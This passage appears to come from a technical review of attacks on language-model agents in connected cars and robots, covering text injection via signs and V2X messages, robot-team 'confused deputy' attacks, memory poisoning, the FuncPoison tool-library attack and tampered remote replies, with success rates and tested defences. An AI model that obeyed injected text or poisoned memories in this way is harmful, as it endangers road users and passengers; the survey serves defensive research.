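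A V2X message has no colours or lettering to optimise, so an attacker could not use CHAI's second stage. They could still use the first stage, choosing the wording, which mattered more in the driving test. Poorly chosen wording lowered the attack's success rate from 84% to 58%, while plain colours lowered it only to 66%. The text of a V2X message would also reach the prompt exactly as the sender wrote it, whereas a camera can miss or misread a sign.

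The main difference is that anyone can put up a sign, but a V2X sender needs valid credentials. The team that presented CHAI at a conference in 2026 plans to explore ways to authenticate written instructions, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. In its paper, however, the team doubts that authentication can solve the problem on public streets, where a car must also respond to strangers, such as a worker directing traffic with a hand-held sign.

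*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks like CHAI from attacks that corrupt a sensor's signal. In attacks like CHAI, the camera and the model read the sign correctly, but the model gives the words too much authority. An injection in a V2X message exploits the same error, so better reception or cleaner data would not prevent the attack.

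### A road-closed sign and an advertisement

A detour sign that reads "turn right" should override a passenger's request to drive straight on, but an advertisement with the same words should not. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call a model's difficulty in telling these cases apart "trust boundary confusion". A model with this problem may ignore a genuine sign or follow a misleading one.

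The researchers demonstrated both errors with edited street scenes in which the user had asked the car to drive ahead. An unprotected model turned right because of a billboard, and in another scene it drove on despite a road-closed sign. These single examples show that the errors can happen, but not how often.

The success rates come from other tasks, including one in which an assistant edited pictures and another in which a robot planned how to handle household objects. The researchers printed text in a corner of each image and checked whether the model's plan was closer to that text than to the user's request. Some of the text was helpful, such as copyright notices and a warning that a microwave was out of use, and some was misleading, with instructions to do something unsafe or unrelated.

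Most of the seven models could read the text reliably, but they seldom acted on it. The table shows how often they followed each kind of text, with and without the researchers' proposed defence.

| Model | Misleading text followed, without → with defence | Helpful text followed, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100% |
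| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 97.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 3.0% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 91.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.5% → 0.7% | 2.0% → 90.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

Without any defence, GPT-5 and DeepSeek ignored all the misleading text, but they also ignored nearly all the helpful text. A V2X planner that ignores every roadworks notice would likewise look perfectly secure in a test that contained only attacks.

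Chang and colleagues also tried a filter that removes all text from the image. With GPT-4o, it stopped every misleading instruction in all seven styles of injection they tested, but it also stopped the model from using any helpful text. On the road, this filter would remove the road-closed sign along with the advertisement. A planner that discarded every V2X notice would be equally safe from injection but would lose the warnings. Typed fields avoid some of this loss because they keep any facts that fit into them.

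The proposed defence divides the work among three calls to a model:

1. The first call writes down all the text and symbols in the image, without judging them.

2. The second compares this list with the user's request and with safety rules for the setting. It decides whether the text is a legitimate constraint or an attempt to change the task.

3. The third makes the plan. If the text is legitimate, the software withholds the user's request and the model plans from the text. If the text is misleading, the software tells the model to ignore it.

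The most successful injection combined an instruction for GPT-4o to ignore its earlier instructions with a false claim that the original task was finished. The defence cut this injection's success rate from 28.7% to 0.7%. The model followed helpful text in the same style in 86% of cases, up from 53%.

The defence needs all three calls. When the researchers left out the judgement step, Gemini followed misleading text in 36% of cases, compared with 5.5% with no defence. Writing the words out apparently made the model more likely to follow them. V2X text is already written out when it reaches a prompt, so the low rates for signs in images may underestimate how often models would follow it.

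The second call also has to read the attacker's words, as the checks in SafeCoop do. Chang and colleagues warn that a false claim of completion becomes a text injection once the first call has transcribed it. The judgement is also a single yes or no, so if an attacker adds an instruction to a genuine roadworks notice, the defence may accept both or reject both. The researchers acknowledge that the time taken by three calls in a row is a problem for driving.

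A V2X system could make the judgement easier because its messages, unlike road signs, come with certificates. Once conventional software had checked the sender's permissions, the model would only have to judge text from senders authorised to send that kind of message, though some of them may still be dishonest.

### Text placed in the driving prompt

Two other studies altered the text in a driving model's prompt, which is also where a V2X notice would arrive. The attacker in *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) can add an instruction, while the attacker in ReasonBreak (Teymoorianfard and colleagues) can only garble text that is already there, so the two studies' success rates are not comparable.

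Liao and colleagues had models predict a car's path for the next three seconds from sensor data and a text prompt, using 5,689 moments from 250 recorded drives. The researchers inserted a sentence telling the model to ignore everything else and answer with a meaningless word, and placed it at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt.

Their own model, RoboDriveVLM, then failed to produce a usable path in 2,916 cases, or 51%. Reconstructions of two earlier designs, OpenEMMA and DriveVLM, failed in 44% and 12% of cases. When RoboDriveVLM did produce a path, it was about as accurate as before the attack. The attack could stop the model from planning, but it did not steer the car and was not designed to. A real car would need a conventional planner that could take over at once.

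Another test by Liao and colleagues comes closer to steering the model. They added commands that a driver might give, some harmless and some dangerous, such as running a red light. They conclude that most models withstood the commands, but the share of RoboDriveVLM's predicted paths that led to a collision rose from 0.14% to 0.23%, an increase of about 60% from a very low level. This test was also open-loop.

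The proposed defense adapts the model briefly before use. The model processes 32 sample cases with the camera alone, with lidar alone and with all its sensors. It then trains on whichever of its own answers it rates most probable. After this adaptation, the injected sentence caused 32 failures instead of 2,916. However, the samples came from the test data, and every injection used the same template. The model may have learned to ignore that one sentence, so the result is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who writes a different one.

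This injection enters the model more like a V2X message than any other test in this section, because it is plain text in a driving prompt. But the attacker could place it anywhere in the prompt, even before the developer's instructions, while a V2X sender would normally control only the line containing their own message.

The study also tested accidental damage to the prompt. Deleting random words did much more harm than adding commands, raising RoboDriveVLM's average path error from 0.39 to 1.35 metres. Liao and colleagues name V2X radio links as one possible source of damaged characters. The signature check would catch such damage in a V2X message, unless the damage happened inside the car after the check.

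ReasonBreak's attacker cannot add instructions, so the large path changes described earlier are evidence that the model is fragile, not that it obeys outside text. One version of the Alpamayo model also accepts navigation commands, and garbling those was about as effective. In a V2X system, route guidance from a fleet server could use the same input. Unlike ReasonBreak's attacker, an authorised sender could write a clear instruction as well as garble the text.

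When Teymoorianfard and colleagues gave the models correctly written malicious requests instead, both largely ignored them. This result is hard to compare with RoboDriveVLM's 51% failure rate because the models, their training and the injected text were all different. The Alpamayo models also rely mainly on their cameras and treat text as a minor input. GPT-5's results with printed text show that a model can resist misleading text by paying little attention to any text, so the Alpamayo result is encouraging only if the models would still act on a genuine warning.

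### The confused deputy

Unlike a sign or an inserted sentence, which comes from outside the system, a V2X message may come from a recognised partner, and this can make a model more likely to accept it. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers 58 records of attacks on physical machines controlled by AI models, collected up to August 2026, and lists trust between such machines among the least studied areas.

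Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of trust in teams of robots that use language models to plan, in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*. They describe it as a "confused deputy" problem. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. A robot may refuse an unsafe request from a stranger but accept it if a teammate passes it on as a status report or the team's planner includes it in an update. The request then carries the teammate's authority, although nobody has checked it.

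Cars that exchange descriptions could also pass on false text from a road sign, and LangCoop's design would allow this. Suppose one car's camera sees a false "left lane closed" sign, and its model includes the closure in the description it sends to other cars. A car further back that never sees the sign receives a correctly signed report from an uncompromised car, so its signature check finds nothing wrong.

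The researchers compared three ways to organise a team:

- **Direct messages:** each robot has its own model, and the robots agree on their actions by writing to one another. LangCoop's cars cooperate in a similar way.
- **An initial central plan:** a central model proposes a plan, and the robots then work out the details among themselves.
- **A central planner throughout:** robots report only to the central model, which revises the plan and gives each robot its task. The server that commands five cars in an earlier example works much like this.

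They also compared two attackers. An outsider can only talk to one robot in ordinary language and has to get it to repeat a claim to the others, much as someone might phone a traffic control centre with a false report that the centre then broadcasts under its own signature. An insider controls one robot and can send messages in its name, which corresponds to an authorised V2X attacker.

### How far the claims spread

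The five tasks included patrolling a warehouse, working in a hospital and handing over valuable items. For each task, the researchers listed the possible unsafe actions, such as leaving an assigned zone, using a camera in a private area or approving a false handover. They ran the teams in a simulator with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3, which are all old models now.

The table shows the average share of these unsafe actions that the attacks triggered, calculated from the published results for each task and model. In half the tests, the robots' prompts included safety rules for the task.

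| Organisation of the team | Outsider, with safety rules | Outsider, without | Insider, with safety rules | Insider, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 62% | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Initial central plan | 56% | 65% | 38% | 70% |
| Central planner throughout | 16% | 39% | 26% | 57% |

The paper's abstract gives higher figures, such as 88.3% for teams that use a central planner throughout. That figure comes from the most successful combination, in which an outsider attacked GPT-3.5-Turbo in one task without safety rules. The average for the same kind of team with safety rules is 16%.

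Huang and colleagues conclude that direct messages are the most dangerous arrangement. The comparison is not entirely fair, because teams with direct messages did three of the tasks and the two kinds of team with a central model did the other two. The advantage of keeping the planner involved throughout is better established, because both kinds of team with a central model did the same tasks.

That planner helped mostly by stopping outsiders early. With safety rules, the outsider's claim entered the team's communication and was accepted in 93% of attempts when robots wrote to one another directly, 46% when they started from a central plan, and 30% when they reported only to the planner. An insider does not face this obstacle because their robot already belongs to the team. V2X certificates also mainly hinder outsiders, so the insider's results are more relevant to a false message with a valid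 signature.

Outsiders nevertheless did better than insiders in teams that started from a central plan and had safety rules. This may be partly because the outsider's score includes unsafe actions by the first robot, while the insider's score leaves out the robot the insider controls. Results also varied widely by model. In the drone patrol task, an insider triggered an average of six of eight possible unsafe actions with GPT-3.5-Turbo and none with GPT-4o.

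Time may limit similar attacks on the road, because outsiders needed long exchanges, often of 30 to 100 messages, and a car may be within range of a particular sender for only seconds. Some insiders were much faster. In the warehouse patrol, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3 took their first unsafe action in the second round of messages, while GPT-4o took its first after an average of 26 rounds.

The robot-team tests resemble cooperating cars more closely than the road-sign tests do, because the machines exchange text and act on it. But the robots share a task, so they have good reason to follow one another's suggestions. Cars on a road are mostly unconnected and have different destinations, and a developer can tell a planner to treat other cars' messages only as reports. The robots also used no digital signatures. Signatures would do little against the insider, but they would stop someone without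 credentials from inventing extra teammates.

### Safety rules and labelled claims

Safety rules in the prompt raised individual robots' average score for recognising unsafe requests from 66 to 91 out of 100, and the robots did their normal work as well as before. The rules protected the team less, cutting the average share of unsafe actions from 62% to 47% in attacks by outsiders and from 79% to 54% in attacks by insiders. A rule against leaving the patrol zone, for example, may not help if a teammate reports that the next zone is now part of it.

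The researchers therefore added the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate, a check between sender and receiver. It looks for evidence behind each claim, such as the result of a robot's own inspection, and classifies the claim as verified, unverified, contradictory or in need of a local check. In this mode, the gate forwards every message. Verified messages go through unchanged, and the rest carry a warning that the claim does not prove, for instance, that an area is clear or that someone has given approval.

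The tests used only Qwen3, with safety rules in the prompt and one task for each kind of team. The table shows how often the attacks led to at least one violation.

| Organisation of the team | Outsider, without → with gate | Insider, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 93.3% → 44.4% | 100% → 55.6% |
| Initial central plan | 87.5% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 54.2% |
| Central planner throughout | 33.3% → 11.1% | 38.9% → 16.7% |

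On average, the rate fell from 70.0% to 36.6%, so a note on a message can considerably reduce the message's influence on a language model. But the note doesn't limit that influence as a small numerical weight does. The gate also did little against an insider in a team that started from a central plan.

With direct messages, robots mentioned the false claims more often after the gate was added, but acted on them less. Huang and colleagues suggest that a robot may repeat a claim while noting that it is unverified. This is useful as long as later messages keep the note, since without it the next receiver sees an ordinary report from a teammate.

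To prevent this, they recommend that every claim include its origin, its evidence, the sender's authorisation, the area it covers and its age. Signed V2X messages already provide some of this, including the time and the sender's permissions. But when a device repeats someone else's report, the signature identifies only that device. The receiver still needs to know who first made the claim and whether that sender observed the hazard.

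The tests included only attacks, so they do not show whether the warnings would also make robots disregard true reports. This could be the greater problem for cars. The gate can verify a claim only with independent evidence, and the car behind the lorry has none about the closed lane ahead. The car would therefore receive real and invented roadworks notices with the same warning attached.

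## Fleet servers, stored memory and shared tools

A warning from a roadside unit reaches only the cars within radio range, and it normally expires when the hazard ends. A fleet server can send the same guidance, map change or software update to every car that an operator runs or a manufacturer has sold, and the cars may store what they receive and reuse it for months. An attacker who controls the server can therefore affect more cars, for longer, than one who controls a roadside unit.

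Cars also have more reason to trust the server. They can treat a stranger's broadcast as one report among several, but a fleet car depends on its operator for maps, instructions and software. A consensus check may make matters worse, because other cars in the fleet will have received the same false data and will seem to confirm it. Eslami and Yu warn that one malicious update could reach an entire fleet and that corrupted map data could cause widespread routing failures. UN Regulation 155 lists attacks on such servers among the threats that manufacturers must consider. A single point of access can also expose many consumer robots, and Fortune (2026) reported on a man who gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners.

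### Two agents and a safety check

In Eslami and Yu's two-agent architecture, a server's data would enter a car's decisions through the Personal Agent, which talks to the passenger and queries outside services. This agent also keeps a long-term memory of the passenger's habits and preferences, and uses it to tell the Driving Strategy Agent, which proposes the manoeuvres, what the passenger wants from a journey.

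The deterministic safety check can approve a proposal, request another or substitute a more cautious one. Eslami and Yu gave this check no memory, so it evaluates each proposal separately and cannot detect that a car has driven unusually slowly for a week.

If a server sent a false statement as fleet guidance, it would therefore go straight to the Driving Strategy Agent and affect the current journey. If the server instead sent it in answer to a query from the Personal Agent, and that agent stored it, the statement could affect every later journey too.

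### From a false message to a lasting preference

Eslami and Yu also analyse attacks that start in the communication layer, with forged V2X messages, false data from cooperating cars or altered roadside broadcasts. In one example, an attacker uses a forged identity to send false traffic updates. The Driving Strategy Agent accepts these as constraints and plans a needless detour, which passes the safety check.

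The Personal Agent can react to the same message by speaking to the passenger with unwarranted urgency. If the car also logs the message or uses it to update its record of the passenger's preferences, information from a briefly valid radio message can stay in memory permanently and affect the car after the attack ends.

Eslami and Yu used expert judgement to score each threat from 1 to 4 on how much it affects safety, how hard it is to detect, how persistent it is, and how far it distorts the system's goals. Memory poisoning, the planting of false entries in an agent's memory, scores 4 out of 16 for a manually driven car with a simple assistant and 15 for an automated car with highly capable agents. The score for false messages between agents rises from 6 to 14. Eslami and Yu write that automation amplifies every threat, but in their tables the score for overwhelming the driver with questions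 falls from 8 to 7.

### One false memory entry

They then tested memory poisoning with Llama 3.1, an old model. They added a single claim to the Personal Agent's memory, that minor internal problems meant the car should not exceed about 45 km/h. They compared the target speeds before and after adding it in eight scenarios, some routine and some urgent.

The agents chose 80 to 90 km/h without the entry and 30 to 60 km/h with it. In one scenario the speed fell from 80 to 40 km/h although the driver's request had not changed. The safety check approved all of the lower speeds. Some were above 45 km/h and others well below it, so the agents did not apply that figure as a strict limit. The entry seems to have made them more cautious in general, which makes its effect harder to predict than that of a wrong number in a conventional speed limiter.

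In a second test, the false information came from roadside infrastructure, for example a message that maintenance work had reduced the limit from 80 to 40 km/h. The target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h in one scenario and from 90 to 54 km/h in another. On a residential street, it fell from 45 to 9 km/h after the attacker mentioned harmless-sounding "community initiatives". The safety check approved these speeds as well.

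Both tests confirm that fixed rules stop physically dangerous actions but let through wrong decisions that are physically safe, as the roadworks example suggested. More precise checks have the same weakness. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes SanDRA, a system that calculates all the positions a car could reach after an action and allows the action only if they stay within safe bounds. A needlessly slow car would usually pass this check.

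Slow driving can still be dangerous. A car travelling at 80 km/h gains 11 metres every second on one travelling at 40 km/h. A rule that compared the proposed speed with the surrounding traffic could catch some of these cases, but it would need exceptions for real faults and roadworks. Eslami and Yu recommend comparing V2X information with maps, sensors and earlier data, and recording which memories influenced each proposal, but they did not test either measure.

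They also wrote the false entry into memory themselves, so it is an inference that such an entry could arrive from a server. The inference is plausible because the entry resembles a maintenance notice that a manufacturer might send. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, models the general case. An agent reads false content from a document, message or online service, stores it at the end of the session and retrieves it in a later one.

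Whether an agent stores such content depends heavily on the model. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) gave six current models 108 documents containing planted items in a simulated office. Llama 4 Maverick stored something from all 108, and Claude Haiku 5.5 from only six. Together, the five models other than Llama stored 12% of the bluntly worded items but 53% of the plainly worded ones. The false entry about the car's speed was plainly worded, so it is the kind that models are more likely to store.

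### A false tool in the shared library

Driving agents can also use tools, which are small programs that fetch sensor data or predict the paths of other cars. A function library lists the tools with a description of each in ordinary language, and the agent chooses a tool by reading the descriptions. Long and Li (2025), in *FuncPoison*, attacked this library without changing the models or their standing instructions. The attack has three stages:

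1. The attacker adds a tool whose description imitates the format in which the agent normally calls a tool.

2. The agent follows the pattern and calls the false tool, which returns false data, such as a report that the road is free of obstacles.

3. The agent passes this data to the agents responsible for memory, reasoning and planning, which accept it as an ordinary result.

The format of a tool's description mattered more than its meaning. The agent called a tool with a normal description in 18% of cases, one with a misleading description in 35%, and one whose description imitated a tool call in 98%. The description was enough to make the agent call the tool, whereas in conventional software an extra function does nothing until a programmer writes code that calls it.

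Long and Li tested two driving systems on recorded drives. AgentDriver consists of four agents based on GPT-3.5, and AgentThink alternates between agents that reason and agents that call tools. Each system predicted a path for the next three seconds. An attack counted as successful if the path led to a collision or strayed more than 3 metres from the human driver's path. Long and Li repeated the count with a limit of 6 metres.

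| System and attack | Average path error | Collisions | Success, 3 m limit | Success, 6 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDriver, no attack | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentDriver, poisoned memory | 8.47 m | 3.56% | 80.6% | 50.6% |
| AgentDriver, FuncPoison | 10.52 m | 4.58% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| AgentThink, no attack | 1.57 m | 0.31% | 16.3% | 2.4% |
| AgentThink, FuncPoison | 9.86 m | 3.57% | 84.2% | 79.5% |

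The success rates of 86.3% and 84.2% may not be entirely due to the attack, because about 16% of paths met the same criterion without it. Under the 6-metre limit, which excludes most of these ordinary errors, FuncPoison still succeeded in about 80% of cases. Most successes were wrong paths rather than collisions, and these tests were also open-loop.

The memory attack in the table is AgentPoison, which plants entries that an agent retrieves when a chosen trigger appears. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), it can succeed more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the entries poisoned. It is more elaborate than Eslami and Yu's single-sentence attack, which needed no trigger.

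Long and Li tried eight defences against FuncPoison. They reworded prompts, marked where outside text began and ended, warned the agents about injections, and added safety instructions or safe memories. In their table, the best defence was an instruction that restricted the model's behaviour, which reduced the attack's success rate only from 86.3% to 78.7%. They call marking tool outputs the strongest defence, but the table lists a success rate of 84.3% for it.

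All eight defences change what the models read, and none checks whether someone has altered the library. Conventional software could compare each tool and its description with a signed list, as Guarded-V2X does for background documents. This would miss changes made by an attacker who controls the server that signs the list. Long and Li call for checks on the origin of tools but did not test any. They edited the library directly, but describe a compromised software supplier as the realistic route for an attack. A fleet server that distributes new tools would be another route.

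### Interception between a robot and a remote model

A vehicle may also send its data to a language model on a distant server and act on the reply. Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, studied an attacker who can read and change both the data and the replies. They equipped a commercial vacuum robot with a small computer, object detection and a connection to ChatGPT, then tried four attacks with three older versions of the model. Two attacks injected instructions into the model's input, and two altered its output. The attacker could bypass safety rules, override motor commands and give the user false feedback.

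The survey by Huang, Karthick V B and their colleagues explains why altered replies are especially dangerous. The model may correctly order the robot to stop cleaning, but before that order reaches the motors, the attacker can replace it with one to continue. A better model cannot prevent this, because the change happens after the model has answered.

The standard remedy is to encrypt and authenticate the connection, so that the robot can reject an altered reply. In a car, an onboard safety check would also block a physically dangerous order, whatever its origin. Neither measure stops a harmful but physically safe order from an attacker inside the server, because the server's replies still pass authentication. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat analysis for robots that use remote models, adds that an attacker may steal the robot's access keys or send malformed replies that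 exploit weaknesses in the software that reads them.

Standing instructions need the same protection as replies. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) describes an attack that replaced a consumer robot's standing instructions over a network without any credentials. In one version of the attack, the change survived a restart.

### Recorded origin

Software can record where each memory came from and limit what the agent does with it. Motwani tested this with an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. Outside documents contained unauthorised instructions and false payment details and contacts, and later requests gave the assistant a chance to act on them. In one version, the model saw a label showing each memory's origin. In another, separate software also stopped untrusted memories from triggering consequential actions without the user's confirmation.

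| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The figures give the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. Labels were almost enough for four models but usually had no effect on Llama. In all 990 cases where a model used a memory and had both a trusted and an untrusted one available, it used the trusted one. The labels failed when no trusted memory was available.

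Information must keep a record of its origin even when an agent rewrites it in its own words. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that a rewritten note looks like the agent's own harmless memory. Motwani's software therefore labelled everything the model wrote in a session after reading an outside document. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), where several agents shared a memory, recording the origin reduced the success rate of poisoning between agents from more than 60% to about 3%, although attackers who forged the origin regained some success.

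Checking the content alone is much weaker. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plainly worded false statements to an assistant's memory until they made up 1.2% of it. The assistant's accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. A filter rejected none of the 360 false statements because they contained no instruction, although it had caught 83% of prompt injections in another test.

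Karunanidhi then ranked memories partly by origin. The original setting had no measurable effect. A much stronger setting restored most of the accuracy in a test where the needed facts came from trusted sources, but when they came from untrusted sources, it excluded them and accuracy fell to 4%.

A car will probably label messages from its fleet server as trusted, so a false entry from a hijacked server would get through with a correct label. The record of where each entry came from would still help after the attack was discovered, because the operator could delete everything the server sent during the break-in, including notes that agents had derived from it. Motwani's software can remove a source's influence in this way if the agent kept the record of origin when it wrote its notes.

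### Expiry

An expiry date limits how long a false entry can do harm. In Motwani's test, untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions. A simpler version that applied expiry only to the original text gave no protection, because the model's notes remained. Expiry also deletes useful information. Without an attacker, the required detail was missing for 1% to 7% of requests in the enforced version, partly because the memory had expired and partly because some models had never stored it.

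A language model may still act on an entry marked as out of date if the software retrieves it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (*Revoked but Still Authoritative*, 2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, then tested how nine models acted on what the systems returned. Two systems, one of them with its default filter switched off, returned both policies and ranked the old one first. The models followed the old policy in 43% of trials. Telling them to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37%, while a filter that withheld revoked entries reduced it to zero.

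This test concerned deliberate revocation, but the lesson also applies to expiry by date. A car's software should remove an expired roadworks limit before the planner sees it, because the text alone may not show which of two limits is current.

### Limits on what a server may change

Permissions can restrict what kind of information a server may store and what the agent may do with it. Motwani's enforced version tested a limit on use by preventing an untrusted memory from starting an action by itself. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a limit on storage, allowing only structured entries with little authority into trusted memory. The paper acknowledges that this makes memory less expressive.

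In a car, a map service might have permission to update road data but not the passenger's preferences, the agent's standing instructions or its tools. Like typed fields, this restriction would keep the false sentence about 45 km/h out of the Personal Agent's memory but would not prevent a wrong speed limit in the map data. None of the driving studies has tested such permissions on a fleet server.

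### Confirmation

The agent could also ask someone before storing a claim. Motwani tested a slightly later check, in which the software asked the user before acting on an untrusted memory and then stored any confirmed value as the user's own statement. When the user never approved a false value, no attack succeeded on any model. When the user approved half of the false values shown, 15% of attacks succeeded on Llama and at most 4% on any other model.

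Even without an attack, these protections lowered the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user, from 89–100% to 86% for every model. Each genuine fact from outside required one exchange with the user. That may be acceptable for a new bank account, but a driver cannot answer questions about every roadworks notice at 100 km/h, and often would not know the answer anyway.

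Some systems automatically decide which entries to store in memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes one that stores an entry only if its trust score is high enough and lowers the score as the entry ages. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that an attacker can manipulate trust scores based on content, because a confidently worded injection earns a high score.

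A car has better evidence for some claims. Before storing a notice that an internal fault limits the car to 45 km/h, conventional software could look for that fault in the car's diagnostic records. If the fault was not recorded there, the software could hold the notice back until a technician confirmed it, without asking the driver.
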